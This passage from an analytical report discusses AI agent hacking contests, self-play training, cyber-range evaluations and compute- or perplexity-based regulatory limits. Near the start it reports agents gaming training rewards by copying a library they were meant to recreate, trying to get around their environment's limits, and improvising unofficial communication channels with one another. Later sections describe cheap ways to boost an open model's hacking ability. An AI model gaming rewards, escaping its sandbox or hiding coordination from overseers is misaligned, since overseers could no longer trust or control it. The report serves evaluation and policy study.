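No such comparison exists for this incident, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some details of the main model's training from METR's report, so outsiders can't tell whether that training included attacker-defender contests.

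OpenAI did examine its training records, which are better evidence about causes. Cheating became more common during training, and some of it earned reward. One agent, assigned to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and received full credit. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents also tried increasingly often to get around the limits of their environment. This fits the research on reward hacking, although OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the faulty rewards.

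The records also point to training in cooperation. OpenAI had trained the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents normally worked together through an official tool, but in rare cases they improvised other channels during training. OpenAI thinks this improvisation grew out of their practice with the official tool. ExploitGym did not set the agents against each other, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

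GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, but the small share does not establish that this adversarial training made the model better behaved. The share also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running, and the two models differed in many other ways.

The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the situation. Agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a rate measured in one evaluation is by itself weak evidence of what training has made a model likely to do elsewhere.

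### A better test of spread

The experiment proposed earlier for security training could also test whether deception spreads, with a hidden-role game replacing the network contest. An additional copy of the model would play a game with no hidden information, to separate the effects of practice at lying from those of practice at games in general. Running the hidden-role training with and without an explicit statement that lying is allowed would show whether permission limits the spread.

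The researchers would then measure each copy's ability and willingness to deceive separately. For ability, they could ask it to deceive players in a new game, and score it once as liar and once as questioner. For willingness, they could give it ordinary work in which lying would be convenient, such as a programming task with no solution, where an honest agent would have to report failure.

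## Contests between finished AI systems

Most public contests between AI agents involve no model training, so their results can show which abilities tend to occur together in one system, but not which skills competition produces.

Systems that attack well usually defend well too. Much of this is probably due to general ability, since better coding and reasoning help with both. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that practice at one improves the other.

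### How CyberArena works

Researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions built CyberArena, an attack-defence CTF. Sina Tech's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) reports the results of 466 matches between 12 contestants, each a model paired with a harness.

A match has three 20-minute rounds. The platform plants new flags at the start of each round and cancels the old ones. Defenders can rewrite code and restart programs, and their repairs stay in place between rounds, so an attack that works in the first round may fail in the second. Separate checks test whether each service still works, so an agent that switches its service off loses points. The score gives equal weight to the rounds in which an agent captured a flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and the availability of its service.

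OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 68.5. The top two won 83 and 86 percent of their matches, and no other system won more than 59 percent. The order of the top two is uncertain, since Claude Opus 5 won three of their direct matches, lost two and drew three.

Newer models also beat older ones in the same harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because the harness was the same, the new weights probably caused the improvement. But a new model can differ from the old one in every stage of its training, so we can't attribute these gains to practice against opponents.

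### From undefended puzzles to live opponents

The researchers also gave three of the models the contest's 40 challenges as ordinary puzzles, with no defender and two attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30. In matches that used those 30 challenges, the three models' capture rates by the third round were only 52, 37 and 35 percent.

By the third round, opponents had had up to an hour to repair flaws, and even a perfect attacker can't exploit a fully repaired flaw. The attacker also had to protect its own service at the same time. The results therefore don't show that half or more of the attackers' skill failed to transfer.

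Choosing puzzles that all three models had solved exaggerates the drop as well. If each model had a 70 percent chance of solving any puzzle on a single attempt, it would solve 91 percent of them within two attempts, and all three models would solve about 30 of the 40, as they did. But each model would fail 30 percent of the time on a single new attempt at one of those 30, even with no defender.

Three models with identical scores on the 30 puzzles did not do equally well against opponents. Much of the difference seems to come from skills that undefended puzzles don't test. GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to make its first repair in the opening round, while the other contestants' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag in one round, Sol lost another in the next round 44 percent of the time, compared with an average of 62 percent for the others.

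One match between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 shows why speed matters. GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service after 1.2 minutes, then tested the repair with its own attack. Claude's analysis was arguably better, since it found the same flaw and two variants of it. But Claude held all three repairs for a single update at 18.9 minutes, long after its flag had been captured.

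A model trained on fixed puzzles, as in CTF-Dojo, gets no practice deciding whether to make one repair now or three later. Training against opponents might teach this skill, but CyberArena can't show whether it does.

### Do attack and defence go together?

In CyberArena, contestants that were better at attack also tended to be better at defence. The correlation was 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, but with only 12 contestants the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.96.

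A strong link between attack and defense is unsurprising because an agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit or repair it. The two jobs therefore share a large element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. However, cryptography was the only type of flaw for which being especially good at attack reliably made a model better at defense. The overall correlation thus seems to come more from broader abilities, such as reading code, working quickly and using tools without mistakes, than from knowledge of particular flaws.

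The link was weaker in a contest about ordinary software. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 11 contestants planted and repaired bugs. The planter adds a feature to a real program and hides in it a bug that no visible test detects. A fresh copy of the planter must then find and fix the bug without help, which rules out impossible bugs. The opponent reviews the new code without being told that it contains a bug.

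| Contestant | Wins as planter | Wins as reviewer | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 11.3% | 98.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent | 27.3% | 88.7% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 in mini-swe-agent | 10.4% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 7.3% | 87.3% | 8 |

The best planter and the best reviewer were different models. Across all 11 contestants, win rates at planting and reviewing had a correlation of about 0.57, but this depends on the three weakest, which were bad at both jobs. Among the other eight, the correlation was about −0.3. Eight contestants are too few to establish a trade-off, but these results give no sign that the two skills are positively correlated.

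Claude Opus 4.8 fell from second place to eighth in a different harness, mainly because it won far fewer rounds as the planter. The rules count a missing bug as a loss for the planter, so it may have fallen partly because it didn't produce enough valid bugs. The model's weights were the same in both harnesses, so a contestant's rank can't be used to measure what its model has learned.

Other comparisons also find that an agent's skill at attack can differ from its skill at defense. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that whether agents are better at attack or repair depends on the software, the agent and the type of weakness. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, describes a test by Cisco in which the model that was best at hacking was not the best at investigating attacks or repairing the damage.

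### When most matches were draws

A year before CyberArena, agents were often too weak for attack-defence contests to be informative. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent. Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither side captured a flag and both kept their services running. Only three of the 11 wins came from captured flags. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also found mostly ties when they matched different models against each other.

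Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether AI is better at attack or defence. The answer depended on what they counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

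Defence looks much easier than attack, but the difference is not statistically significant when defenders must also keep their services running. Even without that requirement, the comparison is uneven, because defenders had full control of their machine while attackers started with only its address. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the harness, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind.

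Both sides used the same model, so the matches can't show whether models that attack well also defend well. They do suggest a practical problem for self-play, which is that the attacker gets almost no reward to learn from if neither agent can break in, as in Li's CTF experiment.

### Teams with and without AI

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared teams with and without AI at a November 2025 event. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5 percent of teams, the ratio was only 1.69, though the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. These results predate GPT-6 and are weak evidence of who would win now.

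Hack The Box's 2026 event shows why correlation is misleading here. AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams, but strong teams may simply have been quicker to adopt them. The median solve came after 13.8 hours, down from 26 hours two years earlier, but the challenges, the contestants and their preparation had also changed. The company's data can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI.

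### A difficult network with no defender

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the first successes on it. AISI also gives results for two earlier ranges.

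| Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had no human help, but AISI had turned off its safeguards against hacking, an error in the set-up gave it a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

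The range is therefore closer to a very large fixed puzzle than to an attack-defence contest. It tests long-range planning much better than a 20-minute match does, but it doesn't test how an attacker responds when a defender blocks its route. GPT-5.6 Sol won CyberArena but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so success in short matches does not guarantee success in a long attack. The results also do not show which part of GPT-6's training made the difference.

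### What DARPA's contests left behind

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two large contests for automated security systems. In its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven machines attacked each other's software while repairing their own. The machines predated modern language models and relied mainly on conventional program analysis, so the contest offers little evidence about what a model learns from an opponent.

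Entries in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used language models. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems for finding and repairing flaws in real C and Java programs. The teams competed for the best score on these tasks instead of defending against each other.

DARPA reports that the finalists found 86 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semi-final a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower rates for the final, with 54 of 70 flaws found (77 percent) and 43 repaired (61 percent). Both sets of percentages probably describe the same successes, because 54 is 86 percent of 63 and 43 is 68 percent of 63. The difference seems to be whether the total is 63 or 70 flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

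Between rounds, the engineers had a year to improve their software, newer language models came out, and the set of programs changed, so the large improvement does not measure what the models learned from competing. DARPA saw evidence that finding a flaw can help a system repair it where other methods of writing code struggle. This fits the link between attack and defence in CyberArena, but here the help may come from passing information about one flaw from one step to the next, without lasting change in the model.

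The contest's lasting results were mainly tools. All seven finalists agreed to release theirs as open source, Cybersecurity Dive reported when DARPA announced the winners. DARPA then paid finalists to use their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive later reported. These results on new programs are useful, but they are still security work. The reports give no example of a finalist's system being useful for anything else, and a harness built to find and repair flaws is unlikely to produce better planning or mathematics.

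### When general skill comes first

Skills can also transfer from general training to security. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview to general gains in coding and reasoning. This is plausible because breaking into a system involves reading unfamiliar code, testing guesses and keeping track of a long plan, which are also useful in ordinary programming. But Anthropic was explaining its own model, and confirming the explanation would require comparing models with and without particular kinds of training.

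Trends in the two skills are consistent with this explanation. AISI estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also cites results that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. At those rates, task length grows about sixfold a year in security and sevenfold in software.

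The similarity is suggestive, but the two skills may have grown together for unrelated reasons, such as developers adding more security training over the same period. The security estimate is also unstable. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the newer trend. Still, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one model family, which makes it less likely that they come from something peculiar to one company's training.

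The controlled evidence is less encouraging. In Cyber-Zero, the software-repair models had no visible advantage at security. But those models were small and narrowly trained, and broad improvements in a much larger model could have a different effect.

If general ability improves hacking, general ability and hacking will be correlated even when security practice improves nothing else. Suppose general ability accounts for 85 percent of the variation in both attack scores and defence scores, each taken separately, and the remaining influences are unrelated. The correlation between attack and defence would then be 0.85, the same as in CyberArena, with no transfer between the two skills. The same arithmetic applies to a correlation between hacking and mathematics or office work.

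Adding more contestants would only make the estimate of the same correlation more precise. The experiment proposed earlier for security training would be more informative, because it trains one copy of a model on ordinary computer work and another on security puzzles. If the first copy improved at hacking and the second did not improve at ordinary programming, the transfer would run mainly from general skill to security. If each copy improved at the other's task, the transfer would run in both directions.

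## What this means for capability growth outside frontier labs

A small group can already afford to download an open-weight model and train it in contests. In experiments so far, this training has improved performance on similar tasks, but it has added at most a few points on reasoning tests for models that already had good post-training. A group that starts well behind the frontier would therefore probably stay behind, though it could still end up with a noticeably better hacking agent. Rules based on training compute would probably miss this improvement, as would the limit OpenAI proposed in November 2026, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

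### What contest training costs

SPIRAL's training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each on eight H100 processors. Liu and colleagues report that this took about 25 hours for the smallest Qwen model, 28 for the larger one and 16 for each of two Llama-family models. The table uses a rental price of about $4.50 per processor-hour, from the Princeton study described below.

| Project | Hardware for one run | Approximate rental cost |
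| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-RedTeam | Four processors for two to four hours | $36 to $72 |
| SPIRAL, smallest model | Eight H100s for 25 hours | $900 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 512 H100s | $55,000 per day |
| GPT-Red | Similar to some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs | Not published |

These figures exclude failed runs, the search for good settings and the researchers' time. Liu and colleagues warn that many research groups may be unable to meet even SPIRAL's requirements.

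Training data need not cost much either. In GameSmith, the benefit of copying a teacher's games levelled off at about 1,000 examples.

The cheap projects and the expensive ones produced very different results. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red started from a strong reasoning model and trained against a population of strong defenders. Self-RedTeam used the same idea with small models, and its defenders still gave harmful answers to many disguised requests. A group with $900 can copy the method, but there is no evidence that it would produce an attacker similar to GPT-Red.

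Cost also doesn't explain why nobody has run the experiment proposed earlier for security training. Five runs for each of five versions of a small model would cost about $22,500 at SPIRAL's rate. Hacking contests would cost more because their sessions are longer than games of noughts and crosses, but a university laboratory could still afford the experiment.

### What $36 of computing can do

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on small budgets. It examines how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model with eight H100-hours, which cost less than $36, and without a stronger model, human solutions or any other outside help.

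They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges from a contest for high-school students. After removing ten impossible challenges, they kept 54 for development and 36 for testing. They tried five ways to improve the agent:

| Method | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts again after a failure |
| Longer attempts | The agent can take more steps |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its last failed attempt and rewrites its instructions for that challenge |
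| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the harness, using scores on the development set |
| Self-training | The model's weights, by imitating its own successful attempts |

The original agent solved 58 percent of the 36 test challenges on its first try. The best method, refining the prompt without changing the model's weights, raised this to at least 81 percent, or about eight more challenges.

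The comparison favors the improved agent, because it got several tries and the original got one. Prompt refinement did beat plain repetition, so the model was getting something useful from its failures. But an attacker can use prompt refinement only where failure has no consequences, such as when studying a copy of a program on its own computer. A real login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish cases where the attacker can fail without consequences from those where it has a single chance and has to do all its preparation beforehand.

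Self-training is one way to prepare. The researchers collected 33 successful attempts on the development challenges and trained the model to imitate them. After five passes through these examples, the model did better than the original on the test challenges, however many tries it had. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a development challenge on the first try, but its attempts were less varied and it gained less from extra tries. Similarly, the training described in the first section made a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it could solve.

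The study involved no opponent, and both sets of challenges came from the same school contest, so it shows near transfer at most. But it does show that a group outside the frontier labs can improve a hacking agent cheaply without competition. Contest training is therefore worthwhile only if it beats some very simple alternatives.

### How far a small group could get

The case for concern is that contests are cheap, a group can repeat the training on every new open-weight model, and no one has to write answers, because the game or the target machine determines who won. Security suits this kind of training well because a captured flag is clear proof of success and, as Wei and colleagues point out, attackers have strong financial reasons to pay for more computing.

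The limited transfer from attack practice to unrelated tasks is only partly reassuring, because a criminal group that wants better attacks would get them even if the practice improved nothing else. Transfer matters more to whether contests could turn a weak model into a strong general one, and the evidence suggests they couldn't.

The gains shrink as the starting model improves, which may limit how much groups outside frontier labs benefit. SPIRAL improved post-trained models much less than base models, and an outside group would normally download a model that is already post-trained. Longer training may not help much either, since Liu and colleagues saw improvement level off and expect diminishing returns from running their method longer.

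Much of the improvement in other projects came from a stronger teacher model. Li and colleagues got most of GameSmith's gains by having small models imitate Qwen3-32B. CTF-Dojo's models copied larger ones, and Stratagem relied on GPT-4 for grading. Even with this help, SWE-growth's student model closed only a little over a third of the gap to its teacher on SWE-Bench Pro, and a fifth on the command-line tasks.

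A group can avoid needing a teacher by training the strongest open model directly, but any further progress then has to come from self-play or ordinary reinforcement learning. The evidence for large gains is weakest in this case, partly because most of the experiments used small models. A large model might learn more from contests than a small one because it can win often enough to get a useful reward on harder tasks, but training it would also cost far more than $900.

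### Where the starting model comes from

Every group in these studies started with a model that a large developer had paid to train. The capability an outside group can reach therefore depends mostly on which open-weight models are available, and less on the contests.

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months. In CyberArena, the open model GLM-5.3 finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model. A few months can still make a large difference. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy network, which its predecessor had failed to solve.

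Sources disagree about how the open models got so close. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several causes.

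Many of the experiments in earlier sections used Alibaba's Qwen models. If those models learned a lot from American ones through distillation, then some of the skill that self-play brings out came from a frontier lab, and stopping distillation could slow outside groups more than restricting contest training would. If distillation is a minor factor, open models would probably keep improving without it.

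### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of how capable a model may be. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If eight of them run for a day at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the total is

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 operations

This is close to one SPIRAL run, and probably an overestimate, because processors usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text.

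The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for models in the Act's "systemic risk" category.

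California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same number. The table shows how long eight H100s would take to reach each threshold. The estimate for Qwen3-4B assumes 36 trillion training tokens and the usual six operations per weight per token.

| Threshold | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
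| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, ordinary model with unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| EU, a third of Qwen3-4B's training | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| EU, systemic-risk model with unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 years |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 990 years |

A SPIRAL-sized run uses about a thousandth of the compute that would make its operator a provider of a modified Qwen3-4B. A run on Self-play SWE-RL's 512 processors would pass the lowest threshold in about two days, but that threshold applies only when the compute used to train the original model is unknown.

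California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as one that itself uses enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A group that adds a day of contests to a downloaded model uses far less. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from frontier models, but only if the compute cost more than $5 million, over 5,000 times the cost of a SPIRAL run.

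A threshold low enough to cover a $900 experiment would also cover a lot of harmless university research, so the gap isn't necessarily a drafting mistake. The laws put their duties on the company that trained the original model. That makes sense if most of the ability comes from the original training, as the contest studies suggest it does for general reasoning. It makes less sense for a narrow skill like hacking, which a small amount of extra work can improve a lot. Wei and colleagues note that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, explicitly covered some fine-tuned versions of large models.

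### Limiting models by how well they predict text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers compare models by a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

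OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that models will gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

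Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute because it doesn't change if a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. This could matter a lot now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own held-out code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

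Comparing models from different companies is harder because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total log-loss of 2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their average losses per token are 1 and 0.5, so the second looks much better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the labs would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

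The problem for contest training is more basic, because the measure describes a model before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's reply of 4 December. Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but argues that a limit based on this measure alone would have serious drawbacks.

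The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used:

| Comparison | Prediction of text | Anthropic's overall capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |

A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes from OpenAI's own data that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration on its index of model capabilities to April 2024, around the time labs began to focus on reinforcement learning. This timing is consistent with reinforcement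 learning being the cause, but doesn't prove it.

Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. The first is that labs could easily change their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. The second is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If labs needed many more environments, self-play would become more attractive because an opponent supplies new problems without anyone writing each one, but any flaws in the scoring would also matter more.

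### Why contest skill would escape the limit

A perplexity limit would miss gains like GPT-Red's. In OpenAI's experiments, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, but the contests came after pretraining, so they could not affect a score taken at the end of pretraining. Measuring perplexity again after the contests wouldn't solve the problem. The training rewards successful attacks rather than predicting ordinary text, so a model could become a much better attacker while its predictions stayed the same or got worse.

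An outside group would escape the limit even more easily, since it does no pretraining. The limit could still hold the group back indirectly by making the models it downloads less capable. How well this works depends on whether contests only bring out abilities the original model already has, which is disputed. If they do, limiting the original model also limits what anyone can get out of it. If long training chains small skills into new abilities, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues, outside groups could keep improving after pretraining had stopped. The limit would also have to cover developers of open-weight models, which a voluntary agreement among American labs would not do.

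Neither side in the exchange wants to rely on perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal mentions other measurements, and Kaplan suggests three: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first would capture the effects of contest training inside a lab, but not of training that someone else does after the weights are public.

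### Testing models after modification

Wei and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which evaluators modify the model themselves before measuring the risk. They compared seven earlier benchmarks and safety assessments, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American governments, and found that none had tried prompt refinement, workflow refinement or self-training, though some allowed repeated attempts. They recommend that, at a minimum, evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and separately test attacks that get only one chance.

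A developer preparing to release an open-weight model could extend this to contests. It could give one team $36 worth of computing and another $900, let the second team train the model through attack and defence, then test both versions on networks they had never seen. The cost would probably be trivial compared with that of the original training. The result would be easier to interpret than a compute total or a perplexity score, because it would directly measure how well a modified model can break into networks.

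If contest training improves only security skills, evaluators can concentrate on those when they retest a modified model. If it also improves planning or deception, they would need to repeat the tests for those skills too, which would be slower and more expensive. For now, they would have to include at least a few planning and deception tests, because no study has ruled out this kind of transfer in a large model.

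These tests can only give a lower bound on the possible gain. If an evaluator finds a 10-point gain, a group with the same budget could get at least that much, and a more skilled group might get more. The 2025 study left out web browsing, reinforcement learning and help from human experts, all of which a real attacker could use. The bound also goes out of date as methods improve. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so someone would have to keep retesting public models. A bad result would then be useful mainly to the people defending the networks.
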